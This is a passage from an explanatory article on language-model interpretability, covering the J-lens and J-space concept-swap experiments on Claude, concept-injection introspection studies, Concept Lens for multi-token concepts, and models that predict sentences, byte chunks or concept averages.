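lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each token also has its own vector at each layer, a row of W_U J_ℓ, which researchers can add to an activation or remove from it.

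Averaging separates an activation's general effect on what a model says from its effect in one particular text. Suppose nudging the activation along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 in three contexts, and changes the score of "dinner" by 0.9, −0.5 and −0.4. In the first context alone, the direction seems to be mostly about dinner. Across all three, the average change is 0.6 for "spider" and 0 for "dinner".

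The corrections to the logit lens are trained to predict the model's final output, so on questions with an unspoken intermediate step they tend to show the answer, while the J-lens shows the step. However, the J-lens's readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and the researchers can't make sense of some later ones. It also has vectors only for single tokens, so words and phrases that span several tokens need an extension of the method.

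### A swap in two dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues swap two concepts by calculating how much of each concept's J-lens vector an activation contains, then exchanging the two amounts. In a made-up example, an activation has three numbers, the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The two vectors overlap, as we would expect for two small animals with many legs.

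If the activation is (3.3, 0.4, 5), its first two numbers are made of 3 parts "spider" and 0.5 parts "ant", because

3 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.3, 0.4)

A plain dot product would give "ant" a reading of 2.3, but most of that comes from the overlap with "spider". If c_s and c_a are the two amounts, the swap is

h′ = h + α[(c_a − c_s)v_s + (c_s − c_a)v_a]

where α is normally 1.

| | Activation | Amount of "spider" | Amount of "ant" |
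|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (3.3, 0.4, 5) | 3 | 0.5 |
| Swap, α = 1 | (2.3, 2.4, 5) | 0.5 | 3 |
| Double strength, α = 2 | (1.3, 4.4, 5) | −2 | 5.5 |

The third number doesn't change, because it lies outside the plane of the two vectors. Other concepts' readings can still change. A concept with the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) would go from 4.24 to 5.44 in the ordinary swap, because its direction is partly in the plane. The swap edits the activation precisely, but how precisely it edits the model's concepts depends on how much their directions overlap and on what the later layers do with the result.

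### From spider to ant

One of the prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The prompt doesn't contain the word "spider", but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, the model's top answer became 6.

Nothing in the prompt concerns ants, so a model that had only linked the words "webs" and "legs" to the number 8 would be unlikely to answer 6. The model also still gave a number of legs instead of writing "ant", so the edit did not change which question it answered.

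Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping the animals works only by inserting the answer directly, as it could if the vector for "spider" contained some of the vector for "8". They applied the swap at different depths and compared it with swapping the answers themselves. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network. If it had worked only by inserting a 6, the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

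Nanda considered a related explanation of how the model answers questions like "What is the capital of the country that makes champagne?" The vector for "Paris" might be close to the vector for "France" plus a general vector for capital cities. The model could then work out "something French" and "a capital" in parallel and add them, without a step from France to Paris. He thinks this is unlikely in Claude, because at the relevant layers swapping the country works much better than swapping the city.

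The researchers repeated the experiment with 50 two-step questions, each time choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. So these edits often work, but a single J-lens vector doesn't always capture the concept the model is using.

The lens can also show several steps in order. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49. The number 21 reaches the top of the J-lens list first, 42 follows several layers later, and 49 comes last. In activation patching, the same depths mattered for the calculation.

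Another experiment changed a decision rather than an object or number. The model saw a series of past choices between A and B that ended in A, was told that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and had to reply with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad case. Swapping the two sets of words inside the model reversed its choice in both directions. Because the prompt mentioned both strategies, the edit had to act on which one the model had selected. The researchers also used the lens to find some of the model's planned rhymes and changed them in the same way.

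### One swap and several questions

If "France" is a concept in the model, changing it should affect everything the model infers from it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore applied the same swap, from France to China, to several prompts. The model's answers changed to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent. These answers all depend on the country, so they should change with it, and the model still gave a capital when asked for a capital.

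They then tried 16 kinds of question, four each about countries, months, animals and numbers. Each category had four members, which gave 12 possible swaps per question and 192 trials in total.

The replacement's answer came first in 76 trials, or 40%. At double strength, it came first in 101, or 53%. Results varied widely by category. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number swaps did. Month swaps worked some of the time, and animal swaps rarely did. When a swap failed, the model usually gave the original answer, often with the replacement's answer further down its list.

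Most of the failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens reading before the swap. A swap can't remove much of "three" if little of the model's representation of three lies along the J-lens vector for that token. The researchers give two possible reasons for the results with numbers. The model may do arithmetic on small numbers in a part of its activations that the J-lens doesn't cover, or its representation of a number may not match the vector for the number's token.

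This makes the failures hard to interpret. They could mean that numbers are less separable than countries, or only that the J-lens found the wrong direction for numbers. The country swaps are easier to interpret, since the model used the replacement correctly in different calculations without the researchers adjusting the edit for each one. If the model had stored "capital of France", "language of France" and "continent of France" as three unrelated associations, one edit should not have changed all three consistently.

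### The small part that drives reports

Each token has a J-lens vector, so there are more vectors than dimensions, and combining enough of them could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of activations that can be built by adding a few of these vectors, usually 25 or fewer, with only positive weights. The part of an activation in the J-space accounts for at most 10% of its variation.

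To see how much of a single concept the J-space contains, the researchers used a second method of finding concepts. They recorded Claude's activation just before it replied to "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting vector into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

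Yet this part had most of the influence on what the model reported. In one test, Claude had to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and then name it. The researchers tried to replace one item with another, such as "soccer" with "rugby", by swapping only one part of the concept vectors, with all the edits scaled to the same size. Swapping the J-space parts put the new item among the model's top five words in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders.

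That difference is partly built in, because the researchers constructed the J-lens from directions that affect the model's words. It is more surprising that the same part matters for steps the model never writes. For 90 two-step questions, they made vectors for the unspoken concept without using the J-lens and split those too:

| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
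| J-space part of the concept vectors | 61% |
| Everything else in the concept vectors | 28% |
| Everything else, with the concept's J-space readings held fixed | 6% |

The last two rows suggest that the larger part affects the answer mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

The experiment shows that a small, identifiable part of the vector produces most of the effect in these tasks. It doesn't show that the other 93% is an unused copy of the concept. An average taken after "Tell me about France" might include the form of the word, associated facts and preparations for a particular kind of reply. A part can also account for much of the variance without containing much information about the concept.

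### Spanish answers in French

Other tasks barely depend on that part. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish that didn't mention what language it was in, and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question about it. They used four kinds of task:

| Task | Result of the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | "French" instead of "Spanish" |
| Use the language to find something else | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, "Bonjour" instead of "Hola", franc instead of peseta |
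| Continue the passage | Still fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, after the insertion of a French sentence | Still "Yes" |

The results were similar for eight passages. The J-lens showed the language's name about equally often in all four tasks, so a researcher can't tell from a reading alone whether the model will use the concept.

*J-Space* interprets the result as showing that the model uses at least two components or routes for one fact, one for processing the text and another for reports and flexible reasoning. But the researchers applied the swap only to the question, so the passage's tokens still provided plenty of evidence that it was Spanish. The model could continue in Spanish by attending to those tokens, without a second copy of "Spanish" at the edited position.

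The character count that Claude keeps for line breaks is clearer evidence for separate representations. When the model had to continue a passage with lines of about the same length, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. Numbers appeared only when a question required them. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 46, and the same swap changed this to 65. When asked for the *first letter* of the number, it answered F, and the swap changed this to S. Evidently the model has the count in some form throughout, and converts it to a different form to report it or reason with it.

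Researchers can also change one form without the other, because the model can represent a property of the text and the name of that property separately. In another experiment, they showed Claude some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was written in Python. "Python" became much stronger in the J-lens, but the reading of a separate probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, hardly changed. Real Python code did change that reading. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense strongly changed the reading of a probe for tense, while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens list.

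Even in the J-space, a concept can have different functions at different depths. The researchers described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked Claude either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing "France" in the later part of the J-space's range of layers made Claude less likely to say "France" with either instruction. Removing it in the earlier part barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but made Claude fail to avoid France about five times as often. Claude apparently used the earlier representation to rule France out.

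The evidence fits best with several linked representations of each concept that have partly different uses. An experimenter can change the one that the model uses for reports without changing others, which doesn't fit with a single vector that every part of the model reads. Complete and independent copies don't fit either, because the larger part of a concept vector can rewrite the smaller one, and a question can bring a character count into the J-space. Whether "France" counts as one concept or several depends on whether one counts the country, the vectors or their uses.

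Experiments that removed much of the J-space support this division of labour. For each token, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors over a range of layers, except those for words that the model was about to write. Removing them over the widest range reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. Claude could still classify sentiment, judge whether sentences were grammatical and find answers in a passage. Translation and summaries became much worse, so the J-space is involved in more than puzzles. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text it had written then contained the intermediate results.

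### Holding a concept in mind

In most of these tasks, the concept helps the model answer, but a concept could also be active while the model writes about something else. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "orange" first in several layers and showed words such as "fruit" and "thinking" in others. When they told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". Neither the fruit nor the numbers appeared in the copied text.

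These words were neither the current token nor a prediction of the next one. But the prompt did mention citrus fruits, and naming a concept had almost as strong an effect as telling the model to think about it. Telling the model *not* to think about the concept had about the same effect, while telling it that the concept was irrelevant made the effect considerably weaker. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a concept can stay active during an unrelated task than that the model can choose its thoughts. The sum is harder to explain as a repetition of something in the prompt, since "seven" wasn't there.

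Two concepts could be active at the same token without obvious interference, but a concept and a sum were almost never active together. When the model had to hold a concept in mind while doing a sum, the result of the sum appeared in 72% of trials, down from 95%. So changing one mental task can affect another even if their directions in the activations are separate.

After Claude had read several animal names in a list, the J-lens showed animal words in general, including ones that hadn't yet appeared. A single colour word then displaced most of them. When the words in a list were unrelated, only about six remained visible across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer. The J-space seems to hold a temporary category for the current subject. But the J-lens can show a category only through the vectors of single tokens, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the model has one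 representation of animals or many animal words active together.

The researchers also tested whether such concepts are all-or-none. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]", they replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In the early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country and then switched sharply to the other. The test didn't use the J-lens, so the sharp switch isn't just a result of reading activations as a list of words.

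In the later layers, countries therefore come close to passing the third test of distinctness. No ordinary sentence refers to a country that is half France and half China, so it makes sense for a model to represent just one. This may not be true of every concept, since the circle for the days of the week can also represent times between two days.

### Reports of injected concepts

In 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic introduced an experiment called *concept injection*. Researchers add a concept's vector to a model's activations, tell the model that they may have inserted a thought, and ask whether it detects one. If the model names the concept, the vector must have contained enough information for the model to identify it.

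Gurnee and colleagues added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the activations at the user's message, and Claude reported an injected thought about lightning. They tested 100 concepts, and Claude named the right one in most trials. The vector didn't make Claude write "lightning" before the point in its reply where it had to name the thought. This counts against the idea that the vector only pushes the model to say a word at the first opportunity.

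They also looked for attention heads that copy J-lens vectors from one position to another, and switched off the top 1%. The rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%, while switching off other heads from the same layers didn't reduce it. These heads were therefore carrying the concept from the user's message to the model's answer.

An open model may detect injected concepts that it doesn't report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected concepts into earlier parts of a conversation with a Qwen model of 32 billion weights. The model denied that anything had happened, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in the middle layers, and these signs weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection might work, the model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while its false reports rose by only 0.6%.

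The study also measured how much information the model's responses gave about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The responses gave up to 1.36 bits, or 43% of the maximum. This is much more than they would give if they only indicated that something was wrong, but far from reliable identification.

Whether this is introspection is disputed. *Introspection or entropy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model introspects only if it detects its internal state directly and represents that state as its own. The injection might instead disturb the model so that it says "yes" more often. To test this, the post compares answers to the question about injected thoughts with answers to factual questions unrelated to the injected concept. It concludes that current open models meet neither condition. *Latent Introspection*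 used similar control questions and found smaller shifts on them than on the question about introspection.

This dispute matters much less for the question of concepts. Even if the model detects "lightning" only through its effect on later calculations, a vector with the wrong content shouldn't make it name lightning specifically. A bare "yes" is weak evidence, because a general disturbance could cause it. Naming the right concept is stronger evidence, provided that the researchers compare the answer with the model's default guess, which was "elephant" for Claude.

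### One workspace or many useful directions

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with *global workspace theory*, an account of human consciousness. On this theory, most processing in the brain happens separately and without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared store that many processes can use. The researchers claim that Claude has a limited set of representations with similar functions, but take no position on whether it has experiences.

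The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, call the findings a landmark. They also note a difference that matters for the first test of distinctness. Their theory predicts that the brain has particular neurons for the workspace, but Claude's J-space has no units of its own, because its vectors overlap in the same units that carry everything else. If they are right, "spider" can be fairly easy to swap for "ant" even though neither concept has its own part of the network.

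In another commentary, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations, but they aren't yet convinced that these form a single system. Some might be useful for arithmetic and others for writing stories, through unrelated mechanisms. The J-lens selects vectors with a strong effect on later words, so it could pick out all of these even if they don't belong to one system. They also point out that the J-lens lists vectors by token, so "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" have separate vectors, while "sheepdog" may have none. They suspect that the model actually has one representation for each useful concept, and that the J-lens only approximates this set.

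The swap results fit this view. The J-lens finds a direction close enough to "France" to change several answers, but it can't capture all of Claude's concepts if it has no good vector for the small numbers the model uses in sums.

### Results on open models

The strongest evidence comes from Claude, whose weights are not public. Nanda and two collaborators therefore tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They fitted the lens on 25 prompts, since Gurnee and colleagues had found that even 10 gave useful results on Claude.

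They reproduced the multilingual results, both by reading the concepts and by changing them. Swapping the item that Qwen had to name had a positive but weak effect. The test in which the model had to keep a concept in mind while copying worked moderately well. They failed to reproduce the poetry and arithmetic results. Nanda thinks this could be because they made mistakes in their experiments or because the model was less capable.

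On the two-step questions, swapping the unspoken concept changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer directly worked better throughout. This is what we would expect under the alternative explanation, in which the model adds "French" and "capital" without first identifying France. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and pairs such as France and Paris had closely related vectors. Until someone repeats the test with harder questions, the evidence for a separate intermediate step is considerably stronger for Claude than for Qwen.

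His group also found what may be a representation of something more abstract than a country or an animal, the task of working out what a sentence means. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, such as 什么意思 ("what meaning"). These tokens appeared in the J-lens when the model read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous English text, although the text contained no Chinese. Subtracting these tokens' vectors made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a poem in rhyme. Nanda calls this preliminary, because subtracting a vector can also damage the model's performance.

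Smaller models give mixed results. *J-Space* reports that the lens showed "spiders" as the top token in layers 22 to 24 of Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, for a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The logit lens showed it only in later layers. This test involved no swap, so it doesn't show that Gemma used the concept to count the legs.

On GPT-2, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2*, another LessWrong post, fitted it on 30 short texts and then on 150, with almost the same results. In most layers, the J-lens ranked the correct answer hundreds or thousands of places down the list. The J-lens isn't meant for predicting the next token, and it does this worse than the logit lens in Claude too. But the post found that it also did worse on the task where, according to its own theory, it should do better. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large models,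 and they don't know whether smaller ones have a weaker J-space, a less reliable one or none at all.

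## How concepts become output tokens, and models that predict larger units

A model can add only one token at a time to the text, whatever it represents in its middle layers. The vector at the final position must therefore end up giving the right scores to single tokens, and its contents change in the last few layers.

### The last few layers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a simple example of this change. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While Claude wrote the numbers, the J-lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which tracked the count, and others such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In the final few layers, the token that Claude was about to write replaced these words. The researchers call this the *motor* regime.

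The design of a transformer gives a reason to expect this. Later positions can use a vector only through attention, and each layer's attention uses the vectors that enter that layer. After the last attention step, the remaining steps (that layer's MLP, a rescaling and the unembedding) work on each position separately, so keeping "halfway" in the vector has no benefit unless it affects the score of the next token. In earlier layers, the same vector can help with both the next token and many later ones.

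The token-only view therefore describes the last few layers fairly well. Someone who looked only at those layers would find little except the next token, even if the model had used several other concepts to choose it.

### Planning a rhyme in advance

A model can also represent a word several tokens before writing it. The edit from "rabbit" to "mouse", described earlier, took place at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, and it often changed the word at the end of that line.

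A planned rhyme could also shape the words that lead up to it. Suppose a model plans to end a line with "fight", and a researcher replaces this plan with "light". If the model uses the plan from the start of the line, the earlier words may change too. For example, it might write "saw the light" where it would have written "won the fight". If the model uses the plan only at the end of the line, the earlier words should stay the same.

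### Concepts without a token

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it has none for a multi-token concept such as "black hole". Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the intermediate concept, which does not appear in the answer, is "black hole". At layer 24, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth, but that token alone doesn't distinguish "black hole" from other phrases such as "black coffee".

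Adding or averaging the vectors for the two words doesn't solve the problem, because "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector. Gong and colleagues therefore developed *Concept Lens*, which works in two stages.

The first stage proposes phrases by taking tokens from several parts of the J-lens ranking, giving the model the original sentence again with one of these tokens as the start of a concept, and having it complete the concept. Given the right first token, the models completed the concept correctly in 89.9% of cases. But a model that is given the sentence again can infer "black hole" from the clues in it, so a proposed phrase is not yet evidence about the original activation.

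The second stage provides that evidence. The model reads a prompt that tells it to remember the proposed phrase, followed by an unrelated sentence about Paris being the capital of France. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations at words in that sentence, and μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the background values at the same places, the phrase's vector is

v = α₁(h₁ − μ₁) + α₂(h₂ − μ₂) + …

where the weights α add up to one. The subtraction removes most of what concerns Paris and leaves the trace of the remembered phrase. Concept Lens then converts v to the layer under study and measures how closely its direction matches that of the original activation. It scores ordinary tokens in the same way, so "black hole" and "black" compete in one ranking. The score doesn't depend on how likely the model was to write the phrase.

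To test the vectors, the researchers took 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models. They split each word in two, as in air + port, and derived a vector from the pieces. In 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, the closest of the 500 J-lens vectors was the one for the original word. Using the first piece alone or the average of the two pieces gave the right match in at most 66.8% of cases. This is good evidence that the method combines pieces correctly, though only for words that also have their own token.

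The main test used 2,400 sentences that each hint at a multi-token concept without naming it. The researchers tried Concept Lens with the J-lens and with a variant called the R-lens, which gives better readings in early layers. They compared both with Template Lens, which can find only the phrases on a list prepared in advance, in this case 38,400 of them. The figures are averages over the five models, which have 8 to 70 billion weights:

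| | Concept Lens with J-lens | Concept Lens with R-lens | Template Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right phrase among the candidates | 43.5% | 61.7% | 25.7% |
| Right phrase in the top ten | 36.6% | 54.5% | 21.7% |
| Right phrase in the top ten when the researchers supplied it | 89.0% | 89.9% | 74.0% |

A phrase counted as found if it ranked in the top ten at any layer in a band of middle layers. This criterion is lenient, but a random ranking would have met it less than 0.1% of the time.

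Most of the misses happen because Concept Lens's search never proposes the right phrase, so we can learn very little about the model from them. The remaining misses are harder to interpret. Even when the researchers supplied the phrase, it was outside the top ten about a tenth of the time. The derived vector may have been wrong, or the model may have answered without representing the concept, for instance by linking the description directly to "event horizon". Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence can imply a concept that the model's computation doesn't contain.

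They also swapped concepts between pairs of sentences with the same kind of question. When they removed one phrase's vector and added the other's, the other sentence's answer entered the model's top ten in 27.6% to 60.9% of trials, depending on the model and the lens. With random vectors, this happened in 1.7% to 4.8% of trials. In 15.7% to 59.4% of trials, the original answer also dropped out of the top ten. Removing the first vector without adding the second rarely promoted the other answer, so the new answers came from the added concept.

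Reaching the top ten is easier than reaching first place, which the country and animal swaps in Claude had to do. The results were strongest in Llama 3.3 70B and weakest in Qwen3.6-27B. Nanda's group had also found that swapping an unspoken concept in Qwen3.6-27B worked less well than swapping the answer.

Some of the phrases describe a whole situation. In one demonstration, Llama 3.1 8B was given two versions of a puzzle about ages, one of them self-contradictory, and answered "Noor is the youngest" both times. Concept Lens favoured "youngest person" for the consistent version and "contradiction between the statements" for the other. The exact wording comes from the proposal stage, so the activation needn't contain that phrase. But the activation did differ between the two versions in a way that matched the contradiction, which the model's answer didn't reflect.

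### Sentences as units

Some researchers have built models that predict units larger than a token. In *Large Concept Models*, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) argue that current models lack explicit planning at several levels of abstraction, though they accept that token models may learn such levels implicitly.

A model that predicts larger units might score better than a token model because it has more weights, uses more computing power, or learns the same concepts sooner, since its training rewards them directly. Comparing models that use the same computing power rules out some of these explanations, but a difference in scores still doesn't show what the token model represents.

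Meta's Large Concept Models use the sentence as their unit. An existing network called SONAR turns each sentence into a vector of fixed length, a transformer predicts the vector of the next sentence, and SONAR turns the prediction back into tokens. The transformer itself never receives tokens. In this design, a "concept" is everything one sentence expresses, which is much broader than a concept like "spider".

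The simplest version learns to minimise the squared distance between its prediction and the real next vector. Suppose two sentences, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), are equally likely to come next. Predicting either one gives an average squared distance of 1, while predicting the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), gives 0.5. Training therefore favours the midpoint, which may not correspond to any sensible sentence. A token model avoids this problem because it can give two tokens a probability of one half each. Barrault and colleagues had more success with *diffusion*, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into one of the possible vectors.

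They compared versions with 1.6 billion weights to an ordinary token model with 1.4 billion, trained on the same data. On a story-writing task, the token model's text overlapped slightly more with the reference stories (34.9 against 33.6 for the best sentence model) and was slightly more coherent (0.984 against 0.968). Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025), in *SONAR-LLM*, found a much larger gap with models trained on simple children's stories. GPT-4o graded the results of the largest models:

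| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Coherence | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token model | 9.1 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Large Concept Model, diffusion | 3.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Large Concept Model, squared distance | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

SONAR-LLM, the best of the sentence models, also predicts a sentence vector, but it is the only one whose training loss depends on the tokens that the vector decodes into.

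Barrault and colleagues also trained a version with 7 billion weights. Its summaries of news articles overlapped more with the reference summaries than summaries from three ordinary models of similar size did, but they scored lower on automatic measures of fluency and completeness. Those models had different training data, so this comparison is less controlled than the smaller one.

The large version also summarised articles in many languages, although it was trained entirely in English. This ability depends on SONAR, which learned from translations between English and 200 languages and gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors, so the transformer doesn't have to learn the shared representation itself. Qiu's *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* extends the approach to images and video by encoding them into the same kind of vectors.

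The token models did better in the controlled comparisons, so these results provide no evidence that token models are missing something. But they don't show that sentences are bad units in principle, because SONAR may be the cause of the weaker performance. Barrault and colleagues found that a small change to some of SONAR's vectors, typically those for links, references and numbers, could drastically alter the decoded text.

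### Chunks that a model forms from bytes

Another approach drops the tokenizer and lets the network group bytes into larger units. The *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) forms "patches" according to how uncertain the next byte is. After "elephan", the next letter is almost certainly t, so the patch continues. A new patch starts where the next byte is hard to predict, such as after a finished word. A separate byte model supplies these estimates, as *SOMBRERO* (2026) explains. The main network works on patches, but the model as a whole still predicts the next byte. In tests with equal computing power and up to 8 billion weights, it matched models that use tokens.

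H-Net, from Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, learns the boundaries together with everything else. A small encoder produces a vector at each byte, and the network compares a transformed version of it with one from the byte before. If θ is the angle between the two, the score for a boundary is

p = ½(1 − cos θ)

and a new chunk starts if p is at least 0.5. When the cosine is 0.8, p is 0.1 and the chunk continues. When the cosine is −0.2, p is 0.6 and a new chunk begins. The chunks average 4.5 to 5 bytes, about as long as ordinary tokens. Training includes a target for how much to compress the text, so their length is partly the designers' choice, but the network decides where they begin.

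With equal data and computing power, H-Net at least matched a token-based transformer, and a version with two levels of chunks matched one twice its size. The advantage was greater in Chinese, computer code and DNA, where ordinary tokenizers work less well. This suggests that H-Net gains from cutting the sequence in better places. The token-based model may have the same concepts but use more of its capacity to recover them from poorly chosen tokens.

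Both designs force the network to use chunks. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, tested whether a model would form chunks on its own by training one on bytes with no separate stage for larger units. When the model copied strings of English words with the spaces removed, attention in the middle layers concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, and stayed on the same position for several bytes in a row. The model had apparently combined each word's bytes at its end, much as token models combine the tokens of a multi-token word.

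To test whether later layers could work with chunks alone, they divided the text into spans of about four bytes, using boundaries from a smaller byte model, and replaced the vectors in each span with their average. The larger byte model's performance stayed close to normal without retraining when they did this in 7 of its 28 layers, late in the network, but the same treatment seriously damaged a token model in almost every range of layers. The byte model had some help in forming chunks, because it also had learned vectors for short sequences of bytes at its input, but nothing in its design required it to collect a word in one place.

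The experiment also shows that such a model's uncertainty is highest near the boundaries of chunks, and that many of the bytes in between are almost certain. Choosing the first byte or two of a word therefore removes much of the uncertainty about which word it will be.

Wang and colleagues found that byte models predicted text better than token models with the same number of weights, but worse than token models given the same total computing power, because byte sequences are longer and take more computation to process. The byte models' clearest advantage was in manipulating the letters of words, where a byte model with 1 billion weights scored 99.6% and the token model scored 76.4%. Tokens hide some information about spelling, but this doesn't mean that token models lack concepts.

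### Training on the next "concept"

A third group of models keeps ordinary tokens but adds a larger prediction target. In Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, a concept is the average of the vectors at four consecutive tokens:

c = ¼(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄)

Their model, ConceptLM, predicts the next such average as a mixture of entries from a learned list, and uses the prediction to help choose the next tokens. Training penalises errors in both the tokens and the averages. The tokens are grouped without regard to meaning. For example, if every word were one token, "Light bends near black holes" would have a group boundary between "black" and "holes". These units summarise short stretches of text, and a good summary may include concepts, but nothing in the method makes one unit correspond to one concept.

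The researchers trained versions of GPT-2 and compared them using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average penalty per token, so lower is better. For models based on the 774-million-weight version, the results on held-out web text were:

| Model | Perplexity | Average score on nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 16.01 | 42.8 |
| GPT-2 with two extra layers, to match the number of weights | 15.89 | 42.8 |
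| ContextLM, which groups tokens but has no separate target for the groups | 15.41 | 43.9 |
| ConceptLM | 15.20 | 44.0 |

ConceptLM clearly beat the model of equal size, but ContextLM had already achieved most of that improvement. Processing groups of tokens seems to help more than predicting their averages. When Liu and colleagues added their method to an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the average gain was only 0.4 points.

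The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, 2026) describes a test of a similar design on a much larger scale. The team's model, which has 8.9 billion weights, scored 2.45 points higher on average than OLMo-3-7B after the first stage of training on the same 5.73 trillion tokens, and 0.59 points higher after the second stage. The extra weights could explain part of the difference, so the team also trained two larger token models on the first 200 billion tokens. The concept model did better than the token model with equal computing power, and came close to the one with an equal number of weights while using 85% as much computing power. When the team added the components one at a time, the concept layers, the extra connections and the concept target each lowered the training penalty.

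The design is therefore more efficient, and its concept target helps. This doesn't show that OLMo lacks what training on the target encourages. The target is an average of activations from the token-level part of the network, so the method depends on those activations already containing information worth predicting.

Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, use "concept" in a sense closer to the ordinary one, for a set of words such as "mom", "mommy" and "mother". Normal training penalises a model for expecting "mother" where the text has "mom". In one of their methods, the training objective instead averages the log probabilities of all the words in the set:

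L = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

The model does best by giving every alternative a reasonable probability. The sets are loose, since the ones for "cake" include "pie" and "cookie".

They trained Llama 3 8B further on about 8,000 sentences and reported that the concept-trained models were consistently better on seven benchmarks. But in their results, a model trained on ordinary tokens scored highest on SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. They also trained 32 concept-trained versions and only eight token-trained ones, which gave the concept-trained group more chances to produce the top score. Even a reliable gain would be weak evidence about what Llama had learned before, because 8,000 sentences are far too few to teach a model what a mother is. The training more likely changes how readily the model uses words it already treats as related.

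### A list of concepts built into the model

Steerling-8B keeps tokens as its units and inserts a list of named concepts just before the output. Guide Labs, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they labelled over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained the model to fill in hidden tokens and to predict which concepts apply. Each concept has its own vector, and the score for an output token is

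score = c₁(e₁ · w) + c₂(e₂ · w) + … + remainder

where c is the strength of a concept, e is its vector and w is the vector of the output token. If "spider" had a strength of 2 and a dot product of 0.5 with "legs", it would add exactly 1 to the score for "legs". An engineer could remove that contribution by setting the strength to zero.

At this stage of the network, each concept has its own entry, just as a token does, so it meets the first test of distinctness by design. The design doesn't guarantee this in the layers below, which compute how strongly each concept is present. Besides the labelled concepts, the model uses others that it discovers without labels, and a remainder that fits in neither group. Guide Labs report that larger models route more of their predictions through the concepts and less through this remainder.

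Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. To compare models at equal computing power, the researchers trained smaller ones with and without the concept module over a wide range of computing budgets. The module made prediction slightly worse, by an amount that didn't grow with scale. The models without the module evidently didn't need it to predict text. They may have learned equivalent concepts on their own or predicted text in some other way, and the scores alone don't show which.

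## What counts as having a concept

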